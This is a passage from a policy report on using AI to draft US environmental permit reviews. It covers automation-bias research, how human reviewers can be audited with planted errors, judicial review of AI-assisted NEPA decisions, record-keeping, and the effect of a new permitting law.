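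## Making human review able to catch errors

Nearly every check for bad sources, stale data or missing effects ends with a specialist's judgment. Interior's order, which calls for a human in the loop, and M-25-21, which calls for human oversight, rely on the same person. The checks work only if that person notices mistakes and has the power to act on them. No published test appears to cover people who review permits, so the best evidence comes from studies of how well doctors, caseworkers and military cadets notice a machine's mistakes.

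### How people respond when the AI is wrong

Critics of AI in nuclear licensing fear automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's output. This bias also leads people to discount information that contradicts that output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that comes closest to a permitting office. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 hard questions about food stamps, such as which medical costs a client can deduct. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy at levels from 53% to 100%.

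Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right, and those with the best chatbots scored 27 percentage points higher. But on questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, seeing it cut accuracy by 18 points. The drop was largest on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%. The caseworkers who saw wrong suggestions weren't rushing more than the others, since both groups typically spent a little over half a minute on each question.

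The caseworkers also had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They accepted some bad advice and rejected some good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so the experiment measured their judgment without sources. A biologist who has a draft but no time to open the surveys is in much the same position.

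Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product would probably be wrong less often, so these figures don't predict a hospital's error rate. But ten correct suggestions were enough to build that trust, and a drafting tool can easily give a permit reviewer ten good paragraphs in a row.

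Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, put automation bias at about 7%, counting only cases where people dropped a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one. These rates don't measure the same thing as the radiologists' scores. The order of work may also matter, because the pathology participants made their own assessment before seeing the AI's.

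Reviewers who see one recommendation at a time have difficulty noticing a bias that runs through many cases, because they have little to compare it with. A hydrologist who reads one finding of "no significant effect" on groundwater can't tell whether the tool produces the same finding for every valley. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, described an experiment in which about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair.

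Reviewers can find some omissions without redoing the work, although *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that they can't. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages with planted faults. The doctors caught omissions about as often as errors, presumably because they knew what such a message should contain, but they caught only about a quarter to a third of each.

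A second AI system can help reviewers catch errors in the text more than it can help them notice missing material. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so an office using this approach can't tell from the results how much time its staff would spend on mistaken complaints.

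### Where people and AI did better together

Despite automation bias, AI assistance improved people's accuracy overall in these studies. In Los Angeles, even caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots scored 8 points higher than those working alone, and the pathology participants also did better with AI on the whole. However, caseworkers with good chatbots scored lower than the chatbots did, so their review made the final answers less accurate than the chatbots' own.

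How much an AI tool helps may also depend on the reviewer. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with eight Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. The officials wrote follow-up questions for claimants and employers with an AI tool in some weeks and without it in others. All eight found the tool useful, but colleagues who compared the questionnaires without knowing which were written with the tool saw no overall improvement. Two officials did improve, and both said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Their questionnaires were weaker than the other officials' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. Two people are too few for a firm conclusion, but such tools may most help staff who tend to leave things out.

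People also seem to resist bad advice better when they know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine experiments and none in four. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker than in experiments on online workers with no stake in the answer. The mammogram study doesn't fit this pattern, since reading mammograms is a radiologist's ordinary work.

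*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also reports some reassuring evidence from real clinics. In its randomized trial, the notes of doctors who had an AI's help were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors with AI help therefore probably didn't copy its output wholesale, but the trial doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

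The way software presents its output can make a large difference to whether reviewers catch its errors. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose which legal provision applied to illegal online content. Some saw an AI's answer with an explanation. Others used "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against the possible answers and leaves the choice to the user. When the AI was wrong, the people using evaluative AI were right 28 percentage points more often than those shown an answer.

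### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, when the evidence suggests they mostly can't. As a result, an agency can use the promise of oversight to justify a tool it could not otherwise defend. Officials and the public feel safer about the tool, though it is as faulty as before. When it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee assigned to oversee it.

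Under the Department of Energy's policy of holding users responsible for AI output, a biologist could be held responsible for approving a bad paragraph on a day with twelve others to read. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi 2025, *Green*).

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine the justification and evidence before the agency adopted the tool.

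The best reply is that Green's evidence mainly shows that badly designed review fails. Many experiments on automation bias asked people to predict things nobody could check at the time, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Much of a permit draft consists of claims that a specialist can check against a document, including acreage, nest counts and the content of surveys. The evaluative AI result also suggests that a better design can prevent many of the errors people otherwise accept.

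This reply works for facts with a source but less well for the findings that matter most. For example, "No significant effect on the bird population" is a prediction, and the biologist who approves it may not learn for years whether it was right. The reply also doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence, because showing that review can work doesn't show that a particular office's review does. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, concludes that governments should test human oversight and not rely on it where it fails. A permitting office can do this fairly cheaply by measuring how many known errors its reviewers catch.

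### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Its software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six, truthfully reporting no earnings. The calculation would show earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, so the person would appear to owe a debt.

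Staff used to investigate such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the government largely dropped that step and wrote to the recipient instead. People who couldn't produce payslips, sometimes from years earlier, could receive a debt based on their average income. Frontline staff raised concerns, and tribunal members overturned individual debts, but neither could stop the method. The government gave it up only after a court challenge in 2019, and later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel".

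The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefits by risk, and officials reviewed the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials got no explanation of why an application had scored high, and that the model counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. Parents had to prove they were entitled to the money, often without being able to find out what was wrong with their paperwork. They could have to repay the entire benefit over a small fault such as a missing signature. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

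An extra reviewer on each Robodebt letter would have achieved little without the power to reject income averaging. The Dutch officials needed to see the reasons for a score and the documents behind it. Both governments also made citizens disprove the computer's conclusion, so an error that officials missed stayed in force unless the victim had the records and stamina to fight it. In a similar case in the United States, a model that Michigan introduced in 2013 to find fraudulent unemployment claims led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000, according to Magesh and colleagues.

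### How permits differ

A permit applicant usually has lawyers and engineers, and wants the agency to approve the permit. If screening software wrongly sends the power company's pole replacement for a full assessment, the company will complain. It has much less reason to complain about an error in its favor. Errors in the applicant's favor are therefore more likely to go uncorrected, and they harm the neighbors, other users of the river and the wildlife.

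Robodebt's victims received letters, but no one notifies the owner of a nearby well when software clears a project without study. As in the benefits cases, the burden of challenging the decision falls on someone outside the agency. An owner who finds out has to persuade a court that the agency was wrong, and for an energy project the new law allows only 150 days to sue.

Large projects are better protected against errors because other agencies, opponents and sometimes judges read the impact statement. Its writers also have months to work on it, while a benefits official may have only minutes for a claim. Exclusions and small assessments get far fewer readers. An agency that can't review everything thoroughly should give priority to those documents and to any finding that ends the study of a possible harm.

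### What the reviewer needs

Each AI-assisted section needs a named official who can reject it. For the power line, the biologist should be able to reject the wildlife section, and the BLM manager should be able to reject the whole statement. Both should also be able to object to the tool's method, which Robodebt's staff could not do. There must be another way to produce a rejected section, such as having a specialist with time to write it by hand. Otherwise, the official will have to accept the AI draft to meet the deadline.

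The reviewer has to know the subject. Years on the job only weakly predicted the Los Angeles caseworkers' scores, and their work covered a dozen or more programs. A wildlife biologist, however senior, shouldn't approve the section on groundwater. Reviewers also need to see examples of the tool's past mistakes, because people seem to judge its accuracy poorly from ordinary use.

At a 2025 workshop for environmental professionals, some attendees feared that automating entry-level work such as reading comments would leave too few people trained for senior roles (Nally, Parker and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop Summary Report on Using AI Tools to Improve the Efficiency*). A speaker from Jacobs, a consulting firm that has built a comment tool, replied that its junior staff now learn to work with the AI interactively. They learn the tool this way, but they may not learn what a good wildlife analysis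 looks like. An office could have junior staff write a few sections without AI each year, and also use those sections as a benchmark for the AI's drafts.

Each factual claim should have its source beside it, open at the right page. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, says that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also warns that an AI's explanation of its reasoning doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer. If the AI cites a bird survey, for example, the reviewer should see the survey's text as well as the AI's explanation for citing it.

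Correcting the draft should take no more effort than accepting it. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checking AI-labeled data were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when the fix took extra work. A permitting office creates the same obstacle if its software lets reviewers approve a paragraph with one click but requires a form and a supervisor's signature to reject it.

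The specialist should write down their own view of the key findings before seeing the AI's. For the wildlife section, the biologist could write half a page listing the effects that matter, the surveys to judge each one by, and a provisional conclusion, then compare it with the AI's draft. Like the grid of possible effects in the previous section, this helps the biologist notice omissions. The approach is also consistent with the pathology study, though no experiment described here isolates the benefit of forming a view first. This step isn't worth the time for a routine paragraph on air quality.

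### Testing the reviewers

To judge its reviewers, an office should have a second specialist redo a random sample of approved sections from the original sources, without seeing the first reviewer's notes. Asking whether the reviewers read the drafts carefully is not enough. Magesh and colleagues note that unemployment agencies already do something similar, with federal and state teams auditing a random selection of eligibility decisions every quarter.

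A few clean audits don't prove much. If an impact statement has 60 subsections and the office finds no serious error in six of them, the true rate of faulty subsections could still be as high as 39%. After 60 clean audits across several projects, the upper limit falls to about 5%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to work out when a person could safely stop checking an AI's drafts. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts are faulty, an office would need to audit about 300 in a row without finding a fault. The count starts again with a new model or a new kind of project.

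Audits show which errors got through, and planting a known number of errors also lets the office measure how many its reviewers catch. A coordinator could put 20 errors into copies of AI drafts over a few months, including wrong figures, citations that don't support the claim, superseded surveys and effects deleted from the analysis. Reviewers should know that the program exists, but not which drafts are part of it. The coordinator should keep the test copies separate from the live files so that no planted error reaches a published document.

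If the reviewers catch 14 of the 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 79%, so small offices should pool their results. They should also count omissions separately, since a high catch rate for wrong numbers can hide a low one for missing effects.

Managers need to be careful what they tell reviewers about a tool's accuracy. Lijo had an AI model check another model's drafts of short financial briefs, each with nine figures. When Lijo told the checker that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the checker looked up seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment didn't test people, but it is directly relevant to an office that has a second model check the first one's work and says in the checker's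 instructions that the first is highly accurate.

The office should also decide in advance what will make it suspend the tool. One reasonable trigger is finding a single error in a signed document, if the error could have changed the decision. Another is reviewers catching less than a set share of planted errors, say 80%. A third is a reviewer approving draft after draft without changes, although the office should talk to the reviewer first, since the drafts may be good. The official who orders the suspension shouldn't also be responsible for promoting AI. During a suspension, staff go back to writing documents themselves and recheck every document since the last clean audit.

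### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out these requirements in more detail. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

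That covers the named official, subject competence and the power to refuse. Article 14 doesn't expressly require a minimum time per case, planted errors or proof that overseers catch mistakes. Asking people to stay aware of a bias is a weak remedy, and Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research in which warnings did little good. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data. Two qualified people must separately confirm most matches before anyone acts on them. An agency could adopt that rule for findings that end a review.

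None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU amended the act in 2026 and moved the date for the main group from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. The law firm Cooley says one reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. By late October, only the standard on quality management had been published, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the act regulates too much, says the changes were mostly cosmetic and gave Brussels more time.

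The AI Act doesn't govern BLM's permitting. Even in Europe, it might not cover a tool like the ones described here, because its list of high-risk uses includes public benefits and some safety components of infrastructure but not environmental permits.

### An hour of checking, or ten minutes

Time is the requirement a manager under a deadline is most likely to cut. Suppose an AI draft of one subsection contains 20 checkable claims, and the biologist needs three minutes per claim to open the source, find the passage and decide whether it supports the claim. Checking the draft then takes an hour, which is a fifth of the time saved if the AI saved five hours of writing, but all of it if the AI saved only one.

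That hour covers only what is in the draft. Forming an independent view and searching for omissions might take another 30 minutes on an important subsection.

| Time the specialist spends | Left from a 1-hour saving | Left from a 3-hour saving | Left from a 5-hour saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes: all 20 claims, an independent view and omissions | 30 minutes lost | 1 hour 30 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |
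| 60 minutes: all 20 claims | Nothing | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes | 4 hours 50 minutes |

The ten minutes in the last row are enough to check only three of the 20 claims properly, though a manager who sees only timesheets will be drawn to that row. If two of the claims are wrong and the biologist picks three at random, the chance of missing both is 72%. The biologist could instead spend 30 seconds on each claim, which is enough time to see that a source exists but rarely enough to find out whether it supports the sentence.

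For an impact statement with 60 such subsections, the shorter check saves specialists 50 hours. The drafts contain 120 wrong claims. Assuming that a specialist always recognizes an error after opening the source, the full check finds all of them, while the ten-minute check finds about 18 and misses 102. Lijo suggests dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors to get a break-even point, which here is about 29 minutes per error. The short check saves time overall only if a wrong claim takes less than that, on average, to deal with later. Many would take no time, because nobody would notice or rely on them. But a single one that leads to a new round of analysis could easily use up the whole 50 hours.

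A manager who has only ten minutes per subsection has better options than asking the biologist to read faster. If the software checks reliably handle 12 of the 20 claims, the biologist can check the other eight in 24 minutes. The biologist can also sign only for the claims the conclusion depends on. Otherwise, the office should use AI for fewer subsections, starting with the ones where it saves the most time.

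## Keeping a record that a court can review

A biologist might spend an hour checking the AI's draft on the protected bird and correct three mistakes. If opponents of the power line then sue, and BLM's file holds only the finished section and a signature, the judge can't see that the biologist checked the draft, because courts normally decide these cases from the administrative record alone, without a trial or new witnesses.

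NEPA is one of the most frequently litigated federal environmental statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), though only a tiny share of the more than 100,000 federal actions it covers each year end up in court. Opponents often complain that the agency skipped a required document, misjudged how serious an effect was, or ignored relevant information or comments. They usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, because NEPA has no broad provision for lawsuits. NEPA does let a project's sponsor sue over a missed deadline, so BLM could face lawsuits over both delays and careless reviews.

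### The test a judge applies

Courts usually apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, which the Supreme Court spelled out in *State Farm* in 1983. An agency fails this test if it relied on factors Congress didn't want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. The judge doesn't choose the better route for the power line. The Supreme Court wrote in 1989 that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

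The agency also has to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time. This is the *Chenery* principle, named after a 1943 case. Suppose BLM states in its record of decision that the northern route avoids the bird's nests, but the survey shows that it doesn't. The government's lawyer can't defend the route in court by arguing that it was cheaper. Nor can BLM rely on an explanation it later gets from the language model that wrote the sentence, because that would be a new reason, and possibly a made-up one.

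A third rule is that the official who makes a decision must consider the evidence, though staff may sift and summarize it first. It comes from *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about the fees the Agriculture Secretary had set for livestock dealers, in which the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The case involved a formal hearing, which most permits don't have, so the rule applies to them only loosely. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court added that judges should not question officials about how they made up their minds. Challengers now usually need strong evidence of bad faith before a judge will allow such questioning, which makes the rule hard to enforce.

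### What Seven County changed

In May 2025, the Supreme Court made NEPA cases harder for challengers to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. An appeals court had thrown out the approval, ruling that the EIS, at more than 3,600 pages, did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining the railway might lead to. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The majority called NEPA a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and told judges to give agencies substantial deference on what an EIS covers and how detailed it is.

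Judges can still ask whether the agency acted rationally and took a "hard look" at the likely effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*. An agency can lose in court because it did no review, used an exclusion that didn't fit, or gave an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. *Seven County* also doesn't loosen other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act. More than a year after that decision, the Interior Department's appeals board halted the Nevada data center because BLM had relied on a review of a different project.

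Saren sees a tension with *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision requiring judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. A judge might defer to BLM on a model's settings but decide independently whether NEPA lets software do a particular task. Most challenges will probably concern a specific finding, which favors the agency. The question of what NEPA allows is more likely to come up when a screening tool clears applications without a person reviewing them.

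When an agency loses in court, the judge usually cancels the approval, a remedy called vacatur, but can instead leave the permit in force while the agency fixes its decision. In *Seven County*, the Court suggested that a flawed EIS doesn't require vacatur unless the agency might have decided differently with a better one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster permitting, says in *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* that this language isn't binding and gives judges little guidance.

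### Which AI faults would sink a decision

In late 2025, Saren wrote that no court had reviewed a fully AI-generated EIS. Any forecast of how a court would treat one therefore has to rely on cases about human mistakes.

A court will probably reject a finding if its only source is false. If the EIS says the line won't significantly affect the bird, and the only study cited for that doesn't exist, the judge has no evidence to defer to. The court could also overturn the approval if the finding helped BLM choose the route. If three genuine surveys support the same conclusion, the false source is probably harmless, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to consider whether an error did any damage. The false source could still make the judge less willing to trust the other references.

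An unexplained model output is a problem mainly when the output is the evidence. Suppose a model predicts that the line will kill four of the protected birds a year, but the record doesn't include the model's inputs or assumptions. Opponents can't test the figure and the judge can't tell whether it is reasonable, so the court would probably send the decision back to BLM. If the assumptions were in the record, the court would give BLM's choice of model considerable deference.

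A court reviews the agency's reasons, regardless of who or what drafted the text. If a language model drafts the paragraph on soil erosion, nobody has to explain how the model produced the wording, as long as a specialist has adopted the reasoning and can point to evidence for each claim.

Most dropped comments would be harmless, either because BLM answered the same point from someone else or because the point could not have changed the decision. The hydrologist's letter about the flood channel is dangerous because neither reason applies to it. The letter is in the administrative record even if the tool never quoted it, so opponents need only show it to the judge and point out that BLM didn't reply, and BLM's lawyers can't write that reply after the lawsuit starts.

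A decision would probably survive a challenge even if the official signed it without reading the EIS, as long as specialists had done the analysis properly. Nobody expects a BLM manager to read every appendix, and courts presume that officials did their jobs. Saren expects judges to be stricter and ask whether the signer understood the model's assumptions, data and logic. That seems to go beyond what existing cases require when a competent biologist has already evaluated all three.

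The agency's position is much weaker if nobody evaluated the AI's output. When a tool clears an application and an official just clicks "approve", there is no human reasoning to put in the record. The 2023 amendments to NEPA also require an agency to independently evaluate any document that a project's sponsor prepares, so BLM can't sign a draft from the company's AI without evaluating it independently. Software can also record evidence that paper files never did, such as a log that might show the manager had a 300-page statement open for four minutes. It is uncertain whether a judge would look at the log, but someone challenging the decision would want it.

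### The health department ruling

The closest court ruling so far appears to be about sex education. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services changed the rules for its teen pregnancy prevention grants. New funding notices required grantees to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which roughly means understanding how a healthy body works. The department also ended nearly all the existing grants. Two counties and two non-profit groups sued.

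On August 19, Judge Christopher Cooper held that the new policy was "likely arbitrary and capricious" in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). The ruling was preliminary, made without the full administrative record, and Cooper warned that its conclusions could change. The court's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars the department from carrying out the policy until the case ends. Cooper declined to restore the canceled grants for now, partly because another court may have sole power over them.

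The false citations take up only a few lines of the 61-page opinion. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers had searched for the seven articles cited in the notices and reported being unable to find five of them as cited. Two of the five appeared to be invented, and the other three resembled articles in other journals. Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The judge did not find that anyone had used AI.

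Crosscheck overstates the opinion when it says Judge Cooper found that the department had based its policy on citations that do not exist. Cooper wrote only that the studies "appear" not to exist, and gave many other reasons for the ruling. In its notices, the department didn't define key terms such as "gender ideology", acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, offered no evidence for requiring abstinence education everywhere, and didn't acknowledge how much it was changing the program. The policy would probably have lost even if all seven footnotes had been accurate, so the case doesn't prove that a false citation alone can invalidate a decision.

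The case does show that a false citation is little help when an agency needs evidence. Congress had reserved three-quarters of the program's money for copying methods already proven to work, and the footnotes were supposed to support a method with almost no track record. Crosscheck adds that the real articles behind the garbled references didn't support the claims either. The department had cited one of them for a claim about adolescents' decisions, but it was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners.

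The case also illustrates the *Chenery* principle. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not every program would have to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper replied that such qualifications might be sensible, but "they were proposed by counsel, not the agency". As of September 1, the docket showed no appeal.

Domenech, the Permitting Council's director, told Bloomberg Government that lawsuits claiming AI made a decision are no cause for fear. Officials still authorize the permits, which is a good answer to that claim, and tools that copy data between forms give opponents little to attack. But opponents can instead point to a missing study or an unanswered letter, and the judge doesn't need to know how the fault got there.

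The law firm Beveridge & Diamond is more cautious than Domenech. It says opponents may exploit doubts about AI even where there are no errors, and that it is not yet clear whether courts will defer to decisions that rely on AI. The risk is therefore probably low for most of the projects Domenech described, but higher for tools that draft findings or choose the level of review.

### Saren's proposals

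Saren, a doctoral candidate in law at Emory University, wants Congress to add rules for AI to NEPA. Agencies would have to use sound, current data and systems whose output reviewers can understand, and log how those systems produced each result. They would also have to show how public comments affected the analysis and leave the final judgment to a qualified official.

Saren illustrates the first requirement with an imaginary offshore wind farm, where a model rates the danger to migrating birds as minimal. A method called SHAP could show a judge what drove that rating by scoring how far each input raised or lowered the prediction. In Saren's made-up figures, running the turbines during the autumn migration adds 0.35 to the collision risk, night lighting adds 0.22, and low-intensity flashing lights subtract 0.15.

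The scores describe the model, though, and can't show that its prediction is right. Saren also imagines using a model trained mostly on West Coast birds at an Atlantic site. Its scores would look equally tidy. SHAP also suits prediction models with a limited set of inputs. For a drafted paragraph, the judge would learn more from a source beside each claim.

For the logs, Saren suggests giving every model run its own number and saving the input data, the settings and a digital fingerprint of the model file. An agency that rents a commercial model usually can't take that fingerprint because the vendor keeps the file, but it can record the exact version and date instead. For comments, Saren proposes a table that links each concern to the part of the EIS or the protective measure it affected. In the wind farm example, the table would link a bird group's complaint about navigation lights to the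 lighting analysis, and then to the choice of dimmer lights.

Saren also proposes that judges decide legal questions independently and test an AI tool's reliability under *Daubert*, a 1993 decision on expert witnesses. Under *Daubert*, a trial judge considers, among other things, whether anyone has tested the expert's method and how often it goes wrong. Saren doesn't develop the proposal, and it would be hard to put into practice. A case decided on the administrative record normally has no expert witnesses to screen, and under *Seven County* judges are supposed to defer to the agency on technical matters. The *Daubert* questions are still useful to an agency. BLM's position would be stronger if its record included a test of the tool on BLM's own files, with the error rate.

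If Congress doesn't act, Saren wants CEQ to add AI to its rule on scientific integrity and set up an advisory committee. CEQ has since finished repealing its NEPA rules, so only guidance and the committee remain possible.

### What to keep

Saving everything automatically is easier than deciding later what mattered. For each section that AI helped to write, BLM should keep the following:

| Item | What to save | What it can show |
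|---|---|---|
| Tool version | Product, model version, date, settings, and whether it could search the web | Which system BLM used, even after the vendor retires it |
| Prompts | The full instructions, including standing ones from the office or vendor | Whether anyone steered the model toward a conclusion |
| Sources | Copies of the files the model received or found, with dates, searches and filters | That BLM had the evidence when it decided |
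| Drafts | The model's first version and each later one that a specialist worked from | What the model contributed |
| Edits and checks | Who opened which source, what they changed, and why | That a person exercised judgment |
| Sign-offs | Name, date, the parts the person read, and any disagreement | Who adopted the reasoning |

Comments need the same treatment, with each original letter linked to the tool's summary and BLM's reply.

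The specialist's notes matter most, because software can't generate them. "Reviewed and approved" gives a judge almost no information. A useful note from a biologist might read: "Draft gave twelve nests within a mile. The 2024 survey shows that figure is for the southern route; the northern route has seven. Corrected. Still not significant, because all seven are behind the ridge." The note takes two minutes to write and shows that the biologist opened the survey, found an error and reconsidered the conclusion.

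The biologist should write the note the same day. A note written after a lawsuit starts will look like an excuse, and BLM can't count on recreating the draft by running the prompt again, because the model may give a different answer or no longer be available.

An agency lawyer might reasonably worry that a full file gives opponents more to use. If the log shows that the model flagged a conflict between two surveys and nobody resolved it, BLM would be worse off than if the model had missed the conflict. The office can address this by resolving each flag and recording the reason. Deleting the log once a lawsuit looks likely could lead a court to penalize the agency. People generally have six years to sue a federal agency unless a special deadline applies, so the office should not delete anything until its lawyers agree.

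### What outsiders can see

Not every document BLM keeps is public. The public can read the EIS and the record of decision, and BLM can use them to say where it used AI and who checked the results. If someone sues, BLM also has to compile the administrative record, including the surveys, comments and model results it relied on. Agencies usually leave internal drafts and discussions out of this record. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, accepted this practice unless there is evidence of bad faith.

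Anyone can also request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) without suing over a permit. Agencies can withhold drafts and internal advice from before a decision if release would cause foreseeable harm. They can also withhold a vendor's trade secrets and the locations of some archaeological sites. How these exemptions apply to prompts seems largely untested. BLM might try to withhold a prompt like "Make the case for the northern route stronger," which reveals more about its thinking than "List the nest counts in these six surveys." Staff should assume that a prompt could become public, and the contract should let the agency export and release its logs.

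Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government whistleblowers, has already filed requests of this kind. In March 2026, it sent EPA a series of FOIA requests about the agency's use of AI, the National Law Review reported. Among other things, the group wants to know whether EPA uses AI to help evaluate chemical safety. Someone could request much the same records from BLM about the power line.

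### How the new permitting law affects court review

The president signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a permitting law, on December 3. The Senate had passed it on November 19, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects* (2026). The vote was 62 to 33, according to Focal News' *Senate Passes Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill Overhauling Environmental Reviews* (2026). Congress finished work on it on the night of December 1, according to the White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026).

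The most concrete change to court review is the 150-day limit on suing over energy projects. Supporters think lawsuits have made permits too slow and uncertain. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), which explains the version that senators released in September, calls NEPA reviews "burdensome and vulnerable to litigation". It says the bill would limit lawsuits, including some under the Clean Water Act and some over historic sites, and clarify what a review must cover.

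The September version of the bill would also add a public comment requirement to NEPA. That would help someone whose letter BLM's tool had dropped, because the statute hasn't specifically required agencies to seek comments on a draft. The Senate amended the bill before passing it, so an agency's lawyers should work from the enacted text.

Earthjustice objects, as described earlier, that the law shields even permits that an agency granted illegally. Indigenous groups argued before the final vote that the bill would weaken the government's duty to consult tribes, according to a post quoted in More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*. The Institute for Progress says the bill's section on historic preservation makes consultation a legal requirement while limiting judicial review. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a legal duty protects a tribe less if the tribe has trouble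 enforcing it in court.

An earlier House bill, the SPEED Act, would stop courts from canceling or blocking a project over a NEPA violation. They could only send the review back to the agency, which would have 180 days to fix it. The Institute for Progress says this would give permit holders the most certainty but make it harder for courts to hold agencies to account. Under that rule, a company could keep building while BLM replaced a false source. The institute also notes that neither the SPEED Act nor *Seven County* deals with preliminary injunctions, the kind of order that stopped the health department's policy.

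The 150-day limit makes it more urgent for BLM to complete the record by the day it signs. Opponents will have less time to look for faults, but AI tools can help them check all 300 references in an EIS within days. Anyone who finds a false source after the limit will probably be too late to sue over it, so BLM's own checks are the last chance to catch it.

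## Measuring time saved and quality kept

The logs that BLM keeps for a judge could also show how many hours each AI-assisted section took. Agencies need that number because nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much staff time AI saves on a real permit review once checking is included. Most existing figures come from the tools' developers and the agencies buying them.

### The main claims

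| Claim | Source | What it covers | Compared with | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% "efficiency gains" | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Research with SearchNEPA and ChatNEPA | Not stated | Tester feedback |
| 94% of time saved, on average | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Organizing and summarizing comments, before anyone writes replies | Not stated | Tester feedback |
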